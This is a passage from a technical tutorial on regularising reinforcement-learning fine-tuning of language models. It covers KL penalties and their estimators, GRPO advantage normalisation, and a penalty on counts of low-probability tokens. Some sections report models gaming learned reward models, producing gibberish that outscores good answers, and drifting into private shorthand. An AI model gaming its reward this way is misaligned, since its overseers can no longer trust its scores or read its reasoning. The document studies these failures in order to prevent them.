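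The last row is negative because writing a word that the generator has become less likely to write moves it back towards the reference. Over many samples, larger positive contributions from the words it overuses outweigh these negative ones, and the average cannot fall below zero. The count never includes negative contributions.

All of the penalties are close to zero when both the fine-tuned model and the reference give the text high probability, even if the text is dull. Jaques and colleagues saw a similar effect in a second experiment, where their network wrote chemical formulas as strings of letters. After training with a KL penalty, it produced simpler molecules with more carbon, partly because the original network already gave carbon a very high probability. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but an overall score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

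### When the KL target has little variety

A KL penalty preserves variety better than a likelihood penalty because it includes an entropy term, but it does not guarantee varied output. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the optimal generator under a KL penalty often concentrates on very few outputs. In such cases, more computing power or a better optimiser would only bring the generator closer to that narrow optimum.

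Their argument starts from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the optimum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two outputs are equally probable under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the generator that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is about $10^{43}$ times as likely to write the higher-reward output when the KL weight is 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. A learned reward model nearly always gives different outputs slightly different scores, so this generator would write almost nothing but the top-scoring output.

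When the two rewards are equal, the second term is zero, so the ratio between the outputs' probabilities is the same as under the reference model, whatever the KL weight. This is normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. If one correct answer is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference model, it stays a thousand times less likely.

If plain English and a private shorthand lead to the right answer equally often, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's strong preference for plain English. Sullivan and Koller's proof concerns training on the reward alone, where nothing favours either wording when their rewards are equal. With the penalty, the shorthand can become more likely relative to plain English only if it gets a higher reward, for example by leading to correct answers more often. But if the penalty is tiny, even a small gain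 in accuracy can outweigh the reference's preference. With $\beta = 0.001$, a difference of 0.02 in expected reward multiplies the ratio of the shorthand's probability to that of plain English by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the loss of variety by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Under the formula, the two numbers should keep their original probability ratio. Unless that ratio was extreme, the training process must have caused some of the collapse as well.

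Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every output that scores above a chosen bar. It picks the good output that the reference finds most probable, $z$, and gives each good output $y$ the reward

$$R(z) + \beta\bigl(\ln q(z) - \ln q(y)\bigr).$$

The extra term cancels the reference's preferences among good outputs, so the best generator writes them equally often. On the number task, many runs with MARA wrote 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format. On creative questions, a version with a forward KL penalty averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.88 for a standard method.

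MARA rewards a good output for being improbable under the reference model, which is the opposite of a naturalness penalty. A correct answer in shorthand would get a larger bonus than the same answer in plain English. A developer who uses MARA for variety therefore has a greater need for a penalty on the number of low-probability tokens. The program should subtract this penalty before it compares rewards with the threshold for the bonus, so that an answer full of unlikely tokens can fall below the threshold and lose the bonus.

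*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead seeks variety by maximising the generator's entropy while requiring a minimum reward and limiting the KL divergence. The solution raises the reference probabilities to a power below 1, which flattens them, and the paper proves that its entropy is at least as high as that of the usual RLHF optimum with the same balance between reward and KL. But flattening also makes rare tokens more likely. With a power of one half and no task reward, the rare token in the three-token example rises from 0.1% to 2.2%. Higher entropy can come from more choice among good words or from more gibberish, so entropy alone doesn't measure quality.

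A fall in entropy can be misleading too. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) measures variety separately among correct and wrong answers, and finds that wrong answers are usually several times more varied. A generator's total entropy therefore falls as it becomes more accurate, even if its correct answers are as varied as before. The paper proposes a conditional KL penalty that applies only to the distribution of correct answers. In its experiments, this penalty preserved the variety of those answers and held back accuracy less than the usual KL penalty. It does not constrain the wording of wrong answers, which a count of unlikely tokens would still cover.

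### How the estimate enters the training code

Code for a KL penalty can estimate the penalty correctly and still train the generator towards the wrong target. One reason is that the estimate affects training differently depending on whether the developer puts it in the reward or the loss. In the reward, the program treats the estimate as a fixed number, and the optimiser makes outputs with large penalties less probable. In the loss, the program differentiates the estimate with respect to the generator's weights.

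The choice of estimator matters as well. With $r = q/\pi$ for a sampled token, the three common ones are

$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r.$$

The first KL estimator is the log difference used so far. The third estimator has the same average, but it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. GRPO made it popular as a term in the loss.

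Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that $k_1$ has no useful effect in the loss. For a fixed sample, only $\ln \pi$ depends on the generator's weights, and its average gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The reference model has dropped out of the calculation, so the term adds noise to training without constraining the generator. A count of low-probability tokens would also fail if added directly to the loss. For a fixed output, the count doesn't depend on the generator's weights, so its gradient is exactly zero and the count has to go in the reward instead.

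Putting $k_3$ in the loss does restrain the generator, but with a different penalty. For a single choice, Tang and Munos show that its average gradient is that of the forward KL. The best generator then has the form

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,q(y)}{\lambda - R(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This changes the effect of a count considerably. In the three-token example with a KL weight of 0.2, the rare token gets 90.0% under the forward KL, and a count penalty of 1 lowers this only to 80.0%. Under the reverse KL, the same count penalty lowered it from 95.7% to 12.9%. The factor $e^{-w/\beta}$ applies only to the reverse KL, so a penalty weight tuned with one kind of KL term may be far too weak or too strong with another.

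A loss computed token by token ignores how each token affects the ones that follow. If an odd word makes more odd words likely later, the gradient of the full KL accounts for that effect, but the gradient of the token-level loss doesn't.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four combinations by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on maths problems.

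| Estimator and place | Average gradient matches the reverse KL | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | No | Stable |

The third combination can penalise ordinary words. Suppose the generator writes a word that the reference finds 100 times as likely as the generator does. Under $k_1$, the penalty is −4.6 nats, which rewards the generator for moving closer to the reference. Under $k_3$, the penalty is 94.4, and if that penalty is in the reward, the optimiser makes the word even rarer.

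Both stable versions worked, but $k_1$ in the reward gave better results. With a KL weight of 0.05, it made Qwen's accuracy higher in relative terms by an average of 6.21% on maths and 19.06% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, so these results don't show which version kept the text more natural.

They left out $k_2$, whose average does not equal the KL. Tang and Munos show that $k_2$ nevertheless gives the correct gradient for a single choice when used in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the two estimators by reporting the value of $k_3$ and using the gradient of $k_2$. Both results assume that the text comes from the current version of the generator. Large training systems often use text from a slightly older version, which makes the gradient inexact. Shah and colleagues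 found that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss both still helped stabilise such training, and that $k_1$ in the reward again gave the better final model.

A developer who wants both penalties can most simply use $k_1$ in the reward. The KL estimate and the count then act on the generator in the same way, and the developer can use the factor $e^{-w/\beta}$ to make a first guess at the penalty weight $w$. If the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.05 and each excess token should make an output ten times less likely, the first guess is 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12.

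## Adding the penalty to the training reward

After choosing a threshold, a tolerance and an initial penalty weight, the developer has to combine the penalty with the task reward. The formula so far subtracts the penalty from the task reward. A common alternative is a gate, which gives every output that fails a check the same low reward, even if its answer is correct.

### Subtraction or a gate

Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, used a gate to train reasoning models on maths problems. A response gets a reward of −1 if it repeats itself, exceeds the maximum length, mixes languages or contains garbled characters. Other responses keep their ordinary reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. During training, the generator also produced fluent text that made little sense, and its entropy rose. The researchers added rules to detect low-quality text and a filter based on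 perplexity. They report that the gate prevented training from collapsing.

Their recipe probably needs such a safeguard more than most. It samples 64 responses per prompt at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and it adds an entropy bonus. Its KL penalty gives little protection against slow drift because the reference model is a moving average of the generator's own weights.

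A gate is safer than subtraction when the task reward has no upper limit. The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found scored about 16 points more than GPT-5's answers under a learned reward model. With a penalty weight of 0.2, such text could exceed the tolerance by 80 tokens and still get a higher reward than a good answer. A gate prevents this by giving text that exceeds the tolerance a fixed reward below the normal range of scores.

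When the task reward is 0 or 1, subtraction has two advantages over a gate. The first is that the reward still varies among outputs that exceed the tolerance. Suppose four correct outputs exceed it by 1, 3, 6 and 10 tokens. A gate gives all four −1, so the generator can't learn which is best, while subtraction with a weight of 0.2 gives 0.8, 0.4, −0.2 and −1. The second is that false alarms reduce the reward less. In the earlier binomial example, 7.8% of 50-token human texts contained more than two unlikely tokens. A gate that lowers the reward for a correct answer from 1 to −1 would reduce the average reward for such writing by 0.16, but subtraction would reduce it by only 0.02.

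A gate and a subtracted penalty can also be used together. The gate suits faults with a clear test, such as endless repetition. The count of low-probability tokens also picks up surnames and prices, so it is better suited to subtraction.

### A generator trained with a validity gate

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate in PROPEL, a method for training a generator to write practice tasks for another model, the solver. A program first checks that each task is valid. For example, a code puzzle has to run, and a software bug has to make a previously passing test fail. Invalid tasks get a fixed negative reward (−0.2 for software bugs). Valid tasks get a score from a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen copy of the original generator. The probe predicts whether the solver would succeed on some attempts but not most.

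For code puzzles, the KL weight was 0.05. With the smaller of two solvers, the share of puzzles at the right difficulty rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, and the share of valid puzzles rose from 67% to 91%. But about 74% of the puzzles were about sorting order, up from 32% before training. Taking the lower of two probes' scores reduced this only to 69%, and the share at the right difficulty fell to 17.3%.

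For maths problems, Wolf and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.1, after a run at 0.02 had collapsed completely. Across their tests, lower KL weights produced more useful tasks but also concentrated them more on one topic. Penalising the number of low-probability tokens wouldn't have prevented this concentration, because a thousand puzzles about sorting can all be valid and well written.

The researchers also compared three versions of the reward. Combining the gate with the raw probe score gave the best balance of usefulness and variety. The other two were a version without a gate and one that still penalised invalid tasks but squeezed the probe score into a range from 0.1 to 0.95. This is evidence for checking validity, but it doesn't show whether a gate works better than subtraction, because none of the versions subtracted a graded penalty.

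### Charging the whole output or single tokens

Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives one number for the whole output, which does not identify the tokens that caused the penalty (the credit assignment problem). Training therefore discourages the sensible words in a penalised output along with the odd ones. Over many samples this effect partly evens out, because the sensible words also appear in outputs without a penalty.

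The signal is weaker still in long outputs. GRPO normalises each output's reward into an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update, and its usual loss averages over the output's tokens. For the same advantage, an odd token in a 500-token output therefore gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a 50-token output.

The program can instead penalise tokens individually and keep the tolerance. It counts the unlikely tokens in order, applies no penalty for the first $k$, and applies a penalty of $w$ at the position of each later one. The total penalty is still $w \cdot \max(0, C(y) - k)$.

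Suppose a 50-token output has unlikely tokens at positions 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with a tolerance of 2 and a weight of 0.2. The program ignores the first two and applies a penalty of 0.2 at each of positions 30, 40 and 50. Reinforcement learning normally credits each token with the rewards at its own position and later, so the total penalty is 0.6 for tokens 1 to 30, 0.4 for tokens 31 to 40, and 0.2 for tokens 41 to 50. If the penalty applied to the output as a whole, it would be 0.6 for all 50 tokens.

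Earlier tokens are still penalised for unlikely tokens that come later, which is reasonable if an odd phrase early on led to the later ones. A discount can limit this effect by multiplying a reward by a fixed factor for each step between the token and the reward. With a factor of 0.95, a penalty 20 tokens later counts at 36% of its size. Penalising only the unlikely token itself removes the effect entirely, but then nothing discourages the words that led up to it.

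There is little direct evidence on this choice. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a KL penalty at each token. The text had a perplexity of 33.5 with a discount factor of 0.95, and 41.0 without discounting, which in effect applies one reward to the whole text. The sentiment score rose much less, from 0.605 to 0.651.

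This difference may come mainly from the discount making the KL penalty stronger relative to the task reward, rather than from better credit assignment. A discount of 0.95 reduces the final sentiment reward to 21% of its size for a token 30 steps earlier, while that token's own KL penalty keeps its full size. Lee and colleagues got worse results when they gave their language-model reward word by word, so applying the penalty to the whole output is the simpler place to start.

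### How GRPO changes the penalty weight

If the rewards in a group of outputs are nearly equal, their standard deviation is tiny. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which turns a tiny penalty into a large advantage. The table shows this with illustrative rewards for groups of four outputs.

| Group | Rewards after the penalty | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, one with a penalty of 0.05 | 1, 1, 1, 0.95 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
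| Two correct, one of them with a penalty of 0.05 | 1, 0.95, 0, 0 | 1.05, 0.95, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Three correct, one of them with a penalty of 40 | 1, 1, 0, −39 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.54, −1.73 |
| The same group, with no reward allowed below −1 | 1, 1, 0, −1 | 0.90, 0.90, −0.30, −1.51 |

In the first group, the mean reward is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0217. The penalised output is 0.0375 below the mean, so its advantage is about −0.0375 / 0.0217 = −1.73. In the second group, the same penalty lowers an output's advantage by only about 0.10.

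The standard deviation used for these figures is calculated by dividing the summed squares by the number of outputs, as in the formula for group-normalised training in *C-MORAL* (2026). Some programs divide by the number of outputs minus one, which changes the first row to 0.5 and −1.5 but does not fix the problem.

The size of the penalty has dropped out entirely. If one output in a group of $G$ has a penalty $\delta$ and the task rewards are equal, that output lies $\delta(G-1)/G$ below the mean, and the standard deviation is $\delta\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Its advantage is therefore

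$$-\frac{\delta(G-1)/G}{\delta\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}.$$

Some training methods compute an output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards in a group are equal except that one output is penalised, a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, apart from a small constant that many programs add to avoid dividing by zero. Ignoring that constant, the penalised output's advantage in a group of 16 is −3.87 with either penalty.

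This makes false alarms damaging. If 7.8% of natural outputs exceed the tolerance, 28% of groups of four and 73% of groups of 16 will contain at least one. The problem also grows as training succeeds, because in more groups every answer is correct and only the penalty separates the outputs.

A very large penalty causes the opposite problem. In the third group, one output exceeds the tolerance by 200 tokens at a weight of 0.2. This raises the standard deviation so much that the wrong answer gets almost the same advantage as the correct ones. Limiting the reward to a minimum of −1 restores the distinction. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into programs, describes the general problem that adding rewards before normalising them can let the one with the highest variance dominate.

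One option is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Hou and colleagues do. They only subtract the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt from each response's reward. In the first group, this would give advantages of 0.017 and −0.05, so a small penalty has only a small effect.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards can also fail. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Standard GRPO produced the right format 76.3% of the time, compared with 0% without the division. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the division may have strengthened the format reward in groups where correctness scores were equal. Without it, a small penalty for unnatural text could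 likewise have no effect.

GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up. It then normalises the totals across the whole batch. With a weight of 0.1 on the naturalness part, the penalised output in both of the first two groups would lose 0.23 relative to an output without a penalty, before the batch normalisation. On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised the rate of correct format to 80.7% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises each objective to keep differences in scale from distorting training.

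The weight then means the same thing in every group, but the number of excess tokens matters less. If the other outputs have no penalty, an output gets the same naturalness score whether it has one excess token or 20.

GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss, where the program doesn't divide it by the group's standard deviation. In the first group, dividing only the reward would make the naturalness penalty about 46 times as strong relative to the KL penalty as the developer intended. If both penalties are in the reward, the program rescales them together, and the factor $e^{-w/\beta}$ remains a usable guide. Small differences in the KL estimate will also break most ties between outputs, so the standard deviation will seldom be that small.

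### A fixed weight or an adjustable one

Even without this distortion, changing a weight can have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct maths answers and another for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

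Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked more predictably. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Natural wording is probably an easy objective too, since the generator usually already writes naturally before this training.

The equivalent here would be to subtract the penalty only from correct answers and keep it smaller than their reward. A correct answer in odd wording would then always score higher than a wrong answer in clean English. Hou and colleagues' gate has the opposite priority, so the developer has to decide which of the two outputs is worse. The gate's priority seems right for text that people must read and check.

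A fixed weight can also give different results from run to run. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same KL weight but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the reference. In some experiments, they therefore adjusted the weight after each update. If $D$ is the measured KL divergence and $D^{*}$ the target, the program computes the relative error $D/D^{*} - 1$ and clips it so that it stays between −0.2 and 0.2. It then changes the KL weight by a tenth of that error, so an error of 0.1 raises the weight by 1%.

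The weight rises when the divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. Clipping limits each change to 2%.

A developer can use the same rule for the penalty weight, replacing the KL with the share of outputs over the tolerance. Suppose the target is 5%, as in human text, and the current share is 20%. The weight rises by 2% per update and doubles after 35 updates. But if the generator stays below the target for 200 updates, the weight can fall to less than 2% of its starting value and then take about 200 more updates to recover. A lower limit on the weight prevents this.

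Constrained training reaches a similar rule by another route. The developer asks for the highest task reward for which the average count stays below a limit, and training adjusts a weight called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - C_{\text{limit}})\bigr).$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average count in the current batch and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes these alternating updates to the generator and the weights as standard practice in constrained RLHF. *RedRFT* (2025) applies this kind of update to a limit on gibberish.

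In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop RLHF from over-optimising its reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains and reimplements their method. The developer first finds the reward value beyond which higher scores stop meaning better text, and training aims for that value instead of the maximum. The original method used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. The later researchers found that this made the multipliers react too slowly and stay high after the generator had met the constraint, so they clipped the multipliers instead. A penalty weight that reacts slowly would likewise keep penalising a generator after its text had recovered.

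*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against adjustable multipliers for safety limits because their guarantees hold only on average over training, and averaging a large model's parameters isn't practical. The paper instead uses a fixed weight and a penalty that applies only when outputs exceed the safety limit on average. The counted penalty is similar but applies its tolerance to each output. With a tolerance of 2, two outputs with counts of 0 and 4 would incur no penalty under an averaging rule, since their average is 2, but the counted penalty would penalise the second output for two tokens.

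It makes sense to start with a fixed weight and switch to an adjustable one if repeated runs end with very different counts of unlikely tokens. Either way, the developer should first deal with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When the task rewards in a group are equal, this division cancels the weight, so raising it from 0.01 to 1 has no effect.

### The full reward in pseudocode

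This version assumes a task reward of 0 or 1. Its full reward combines a gate for obvious faults, a deduction for unlikely tokens and a KL penalty.

```
for each prompt x in the batch:
    sample a group of outputs from the generator
    for each output y:
        q  = reference probability of each token in y   # one forward pass
        kl = sum of (ln generator probability - ln q)
        if y repeats itself or exceeds the length limit:
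            score = -1
        else:
            count  = number of scored tokens with q < threshold
            excess = max(0, count - tolerance(length of y))
            score  = max(-1, task_reward(x, y) - weight * excess)
        reward = score - beta * kl
    advantage of each output = its reward - the group's mean reward
divide all advantages in the batch by their standard deviation
update the generator
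```

The program doesn't score required tags. It scales rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of each group, which avoids magnifying a small penalty when a group's outputs are equally correct. Unlike GDPO, this doesn't balance the penalty against the task reward, so the developer may need to raise the penalty's weight if the count of unlikely tokens keeps rising. With a learned reward model, a second gate for outputs far beyond the tolerance would stop a very high score from outweighing the penalty.

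### Restricting which tokens the generator can write

A stricter version of the counted penalty removes unlikely tokens before the generator chooses. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) did this with a frozen language model and a probability threshold. The generator started untrained and learned to ask questions about simple images, earning a reward when a question-answering model gave the intended answer. With a threshold of 0.05, it could choose from fewer than 20 words at each position.

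The intended answer came first 48% of the time, compared with 17% for a generator trained with a KL penalty against the same frozen model. However, ten questions generated for the same image and answer were nearly identical, with an overlap score of 0.95, compared with 0.37 for the KL-trained generator. A threshold of 0.05 is far too strict for a penalty, and a lower threshold might have preserved more variety.

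Ramamurthy and colleagues' method, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), masks all tokens except the smallest set whose combined probability under a recent copy of the generator exceeds a limit such as 0.9. On the film reviews, NLPO with a KL penalty had a perplexity of 32.7, close to the original model's 32.2. Without the KL penalty, perplexity rose to 36.8 and the sentiment score rose from 0.637 to 0.853, so the mask alone was not enough to keep the generator near its original style.

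*Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of the idea, called RLPT. It masks out all but the generator's four most likely tokens at each position, both when generating text and when updating the weights. With GRPO, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 34.7% to 38.3%, and the average over six tests rose from 36.2% to 37.9%. The results on individual tests were mixed, and accuracy fell on one of the two AIME exams.

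Limiting the generator to so few tokens suits maths better than general writing. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the four most likely tokens at each step included 99.9% of the tokens in the model's own correct maths, 95.3% of those in labelled maths solutions and 91.0% of those in labelled answers to general instructions. If misses were independent, fewer than 1% of 50-token passages from the general answers would contain only top-four tokens. Even the top 32 tokens, which cover 98.8% of the tokens in those answers, would allow only about 55% of the passages. Another wording would often be available, but Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a mask may remove a token needed for difficult reasoning.

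NLPO and RLPT both compute their masks from the generator's own probabilities, so, like the CWM rule, they let through any shorthand that has already become likely. A mask from a frozen reference model would block it, but the reference model would then have to run before every token the generator writes, instead of scoring the finished text in one pass. The two models would also need the same vocabulary.

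Hou and colleagues masked unlikely tokens during sampling, using min-p with a base of 0.05, and found that training became more likely to collapse, especially into repetition. AIME accuracy dropped from 29.3% to 11.5%. Pang and colleagues argue that many systems sample from a restricted set of tokens but update the generator as if it had chosen from the whole vocabulary. That mismatch might explain the failure, although neither group tested this.

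A mask is better when the output has a small, known vocabulary or when even one forbidden token would be unacceptable. A penalty with a tolerance is safer for open-ended text that needs names, figures and occasional surprising words.

### Using a gibberish classifier

A developer can also train or download a classifier that detects gibberish. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) wanted their generator to write instructions that sounded like a person's. They subtracted a public classifier's estimated probability of gibberish from the reward, alongside a KL penalty. They found the gibberish term easy to optimise and report that most of the generated text was not gibberish.

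The classifier's training categories include random characters, strings of unrelated words and ungrammatical sentences, such as "Madhur study in a teacher". The classifier can therefore learn to recognise a bad sentence made of common words, even if each word's probability is above a threshold. Its penalty also lies between 0 and 1, so one terrible output can't outweigh the rest of a group.

But a classifier is a learned model, and a generator may learn to produce bad text that it accepts, as generators do with reward models. A good score could therefore mean either that the text is good or that the classifier is wrong. A classifier trained on everyday sentences may also reject code, formulas or technical notes. It is most useful when the developer has labelled examples of the kind of bad text that appears in training. The low-probability count needs no such labels, and the developer can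 list which tokens caused a penalty.

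## What a penalty that is too strong or too weak does

A first guess at the penalty weight will often be too strong or too weak, and the training curves usually show which. The curves worth plotting are the task reward before the penalty is applied, the penalty itself, the number of low-probability tokens per 100 tokens, and the length of the outputs.

If the penalty's weight is too high, the penalty soon falls to zero and stays there, while the task reward stalls below the level that a run without the penalty reaches. Names, numbers and technical words disappear from the samples. As an invented example, "Dr Okonkwo prescribed 40 mg of atorvastatin on 3 March" might become "The doctor prescribed a medicine in the spring", which reads naturally but leaves out most of the information.

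A generator can most easily score well under a reference model by using plain, repetitive wording. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities that a 13-billion-parameter model assigned to several continuations. A repetitive continuation and one with very simple vocabulary had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed continuation in which the word "carrot" unexpectedly modified "sound" had the highest.

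The pressure to drop such words grows with the weight. In the earlier binomial example, 2% of the tokens in a 50-token text are unlikely and the tolerance is 2. Halving that rate to 1% raises the average reward by 0.017 at a weight of 0.2 and by 0.42 at a weight of 5. If the task reward depends only on a final answer, leaving out a name may not lower it, so little in the reward favours keeping the name.

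A KL penalty can also be too strong. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *PrAg-PO* that three GRPO variants omit the KL term because it might limit reasoning by keeping the generator too close to the reference model. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the KL weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The stronger penalty also stopped training from reducing reward hacking, because it held the generator to the base model's mix of honest and hacked solutions.

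If the weight is too low, the penalty climbs along with the task reward during training, because odd wording raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Suppose a shorthand puts an output five tokens over the tolerance and makes a correct answer 10 percentage points more likely. At a weight of 0.01, the shorthand adds 0.05 to the penalty and 0.10 to the expected task reward, so training favours it. At a weight of 0.03, it adds 0.15 to the penalty, so training discourages it.

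| What to look at | Weight too high | Weight too low |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Falls to zero early and stays there | Climbs with the task reward |
| Task reward before the penalty | Stalls below a run without the penalty | Close to a run without the penalty |
| Count per 100 tokens | Falls well below that of human text | Rises above that of human text |
| Samples | Few names, figures or technical terms | Stray symbols, private shorthand |

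Each of these signs can also appear when the penalty is well set. A penalty of zero may only mean that the generator never needed one, especially since many models start out writing more predictably than people do. A fall in the number of names and figures since the start of training is better evidence that the penalty is too strong. A rising penalty may only mean that outputs are getting longer under a fixed tolerance. The responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero lengthened steadily as it learned, so it is worth plotting the count per 100 tokens, which adjusts for length.

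The penalty can also stay low while the text degenerates. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that outputs in a run without a KL penalty grew to about 8,180 tokens of degenerate text, with entropy close to zero. A KL weight of 0.005 kept outputs to about 1,170 tokens and raised final accuracy from 13.3% to 14.1%. If the degenerate text was repetitive, as the low entropy suggests, a count of unlikely tokens would not have revealed the problem.

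### Sweeping the weight

A sweep trains the same generator several times with different weights:

1. Train one run with a weight of zero, but still record the count. This shows how much the text drifts when nothing discourages it.
2. Train further runs with weights about three times apart, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and keep every other setting the same.
3. Repeat at least the most promising weights with other random seeds.
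4. At regular checkpoints, generate outputs for prompts kept out of training. Record the task reward before the penalty, the share of outputs over the tolerance, and the number of names and figures per 100 words.
5. Plot the task reward against the share over the tolerance, with one curve for each weight.
6. Choose the smallest weight that brings the share down to about the level of human text, and read samples from that run and its neighbours.

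These illustrative results come from the ends of six such runs. The tolerance was calibrated so that 5% of human texts exceed it.

| Penalty weight | Task reward | Outputs over the tolerance | Names and figures per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 38% | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 33% | 4.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.70 | 14% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 6% | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 1% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0% | 1.1 |

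Here a weight of 0.1 is the best choice. Raising the weight from 0.03 to 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.01 and removes more than half of the remaining excess. Raising it further to 0.3 lowers the reward by three times as much, makes the text more predictable than human writing and removes about a third of the names and figures. If the rows hardly differ, the developer should check whether GRPO's normalisation is cancelling the weight.

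*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two training algorithms with a plot of this kind, which has one curve per algorithm and shows the reward on held-out prompts against the final KL divergence as the KL weight varies. The two curves differed slightly, but the differences appeared to be mostly noise, which is a good reason to repeat runs before choosing between neighbouring weights.

The task reward on such a plot can mislead if it comes from a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models and then trained generators against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root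 of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and any further training makes the text worse by the gold standard.

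In 2022, Gao and colleagues also varied the KL weight and found that the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved from the reference model. A stronger penalty acted like early stopping, because the generator followed the same curve but stopped sooner. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Shah and colleagues have since shown that results at the same KL weight depend on how the code estimates and applies the penalty, so a sweep of KL weights applies only to the implementation that produced it.

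Early stopping is still a useful comparison for a penalty that counts low-probability tokens. The developer can plot early checkpoints from the run with zero penalty weight alongside the penalised runs. If the penalised runs lie on the same curve, stopping early gives the same trade-off with less compute. If they earn more reward at the same share over the tolerance, the penalty gives a better trade-off than early stopping.

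A count might pass this test because it penalises only one kind of change, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the generator moves in any direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument for suppressing only those updates for which the reward model is unreliable. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, this selective method reached a higher peak gold reward than a KL penalty did at any weight tested.

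The KL weight can also change during training. Ackermann and colleagues divided it by 2 in the second period, by 3 in the third, and so on. This schedule did notably better than a fixed weight, but not as well as resetting the reference model.

### Sullivan and Koller's theorems

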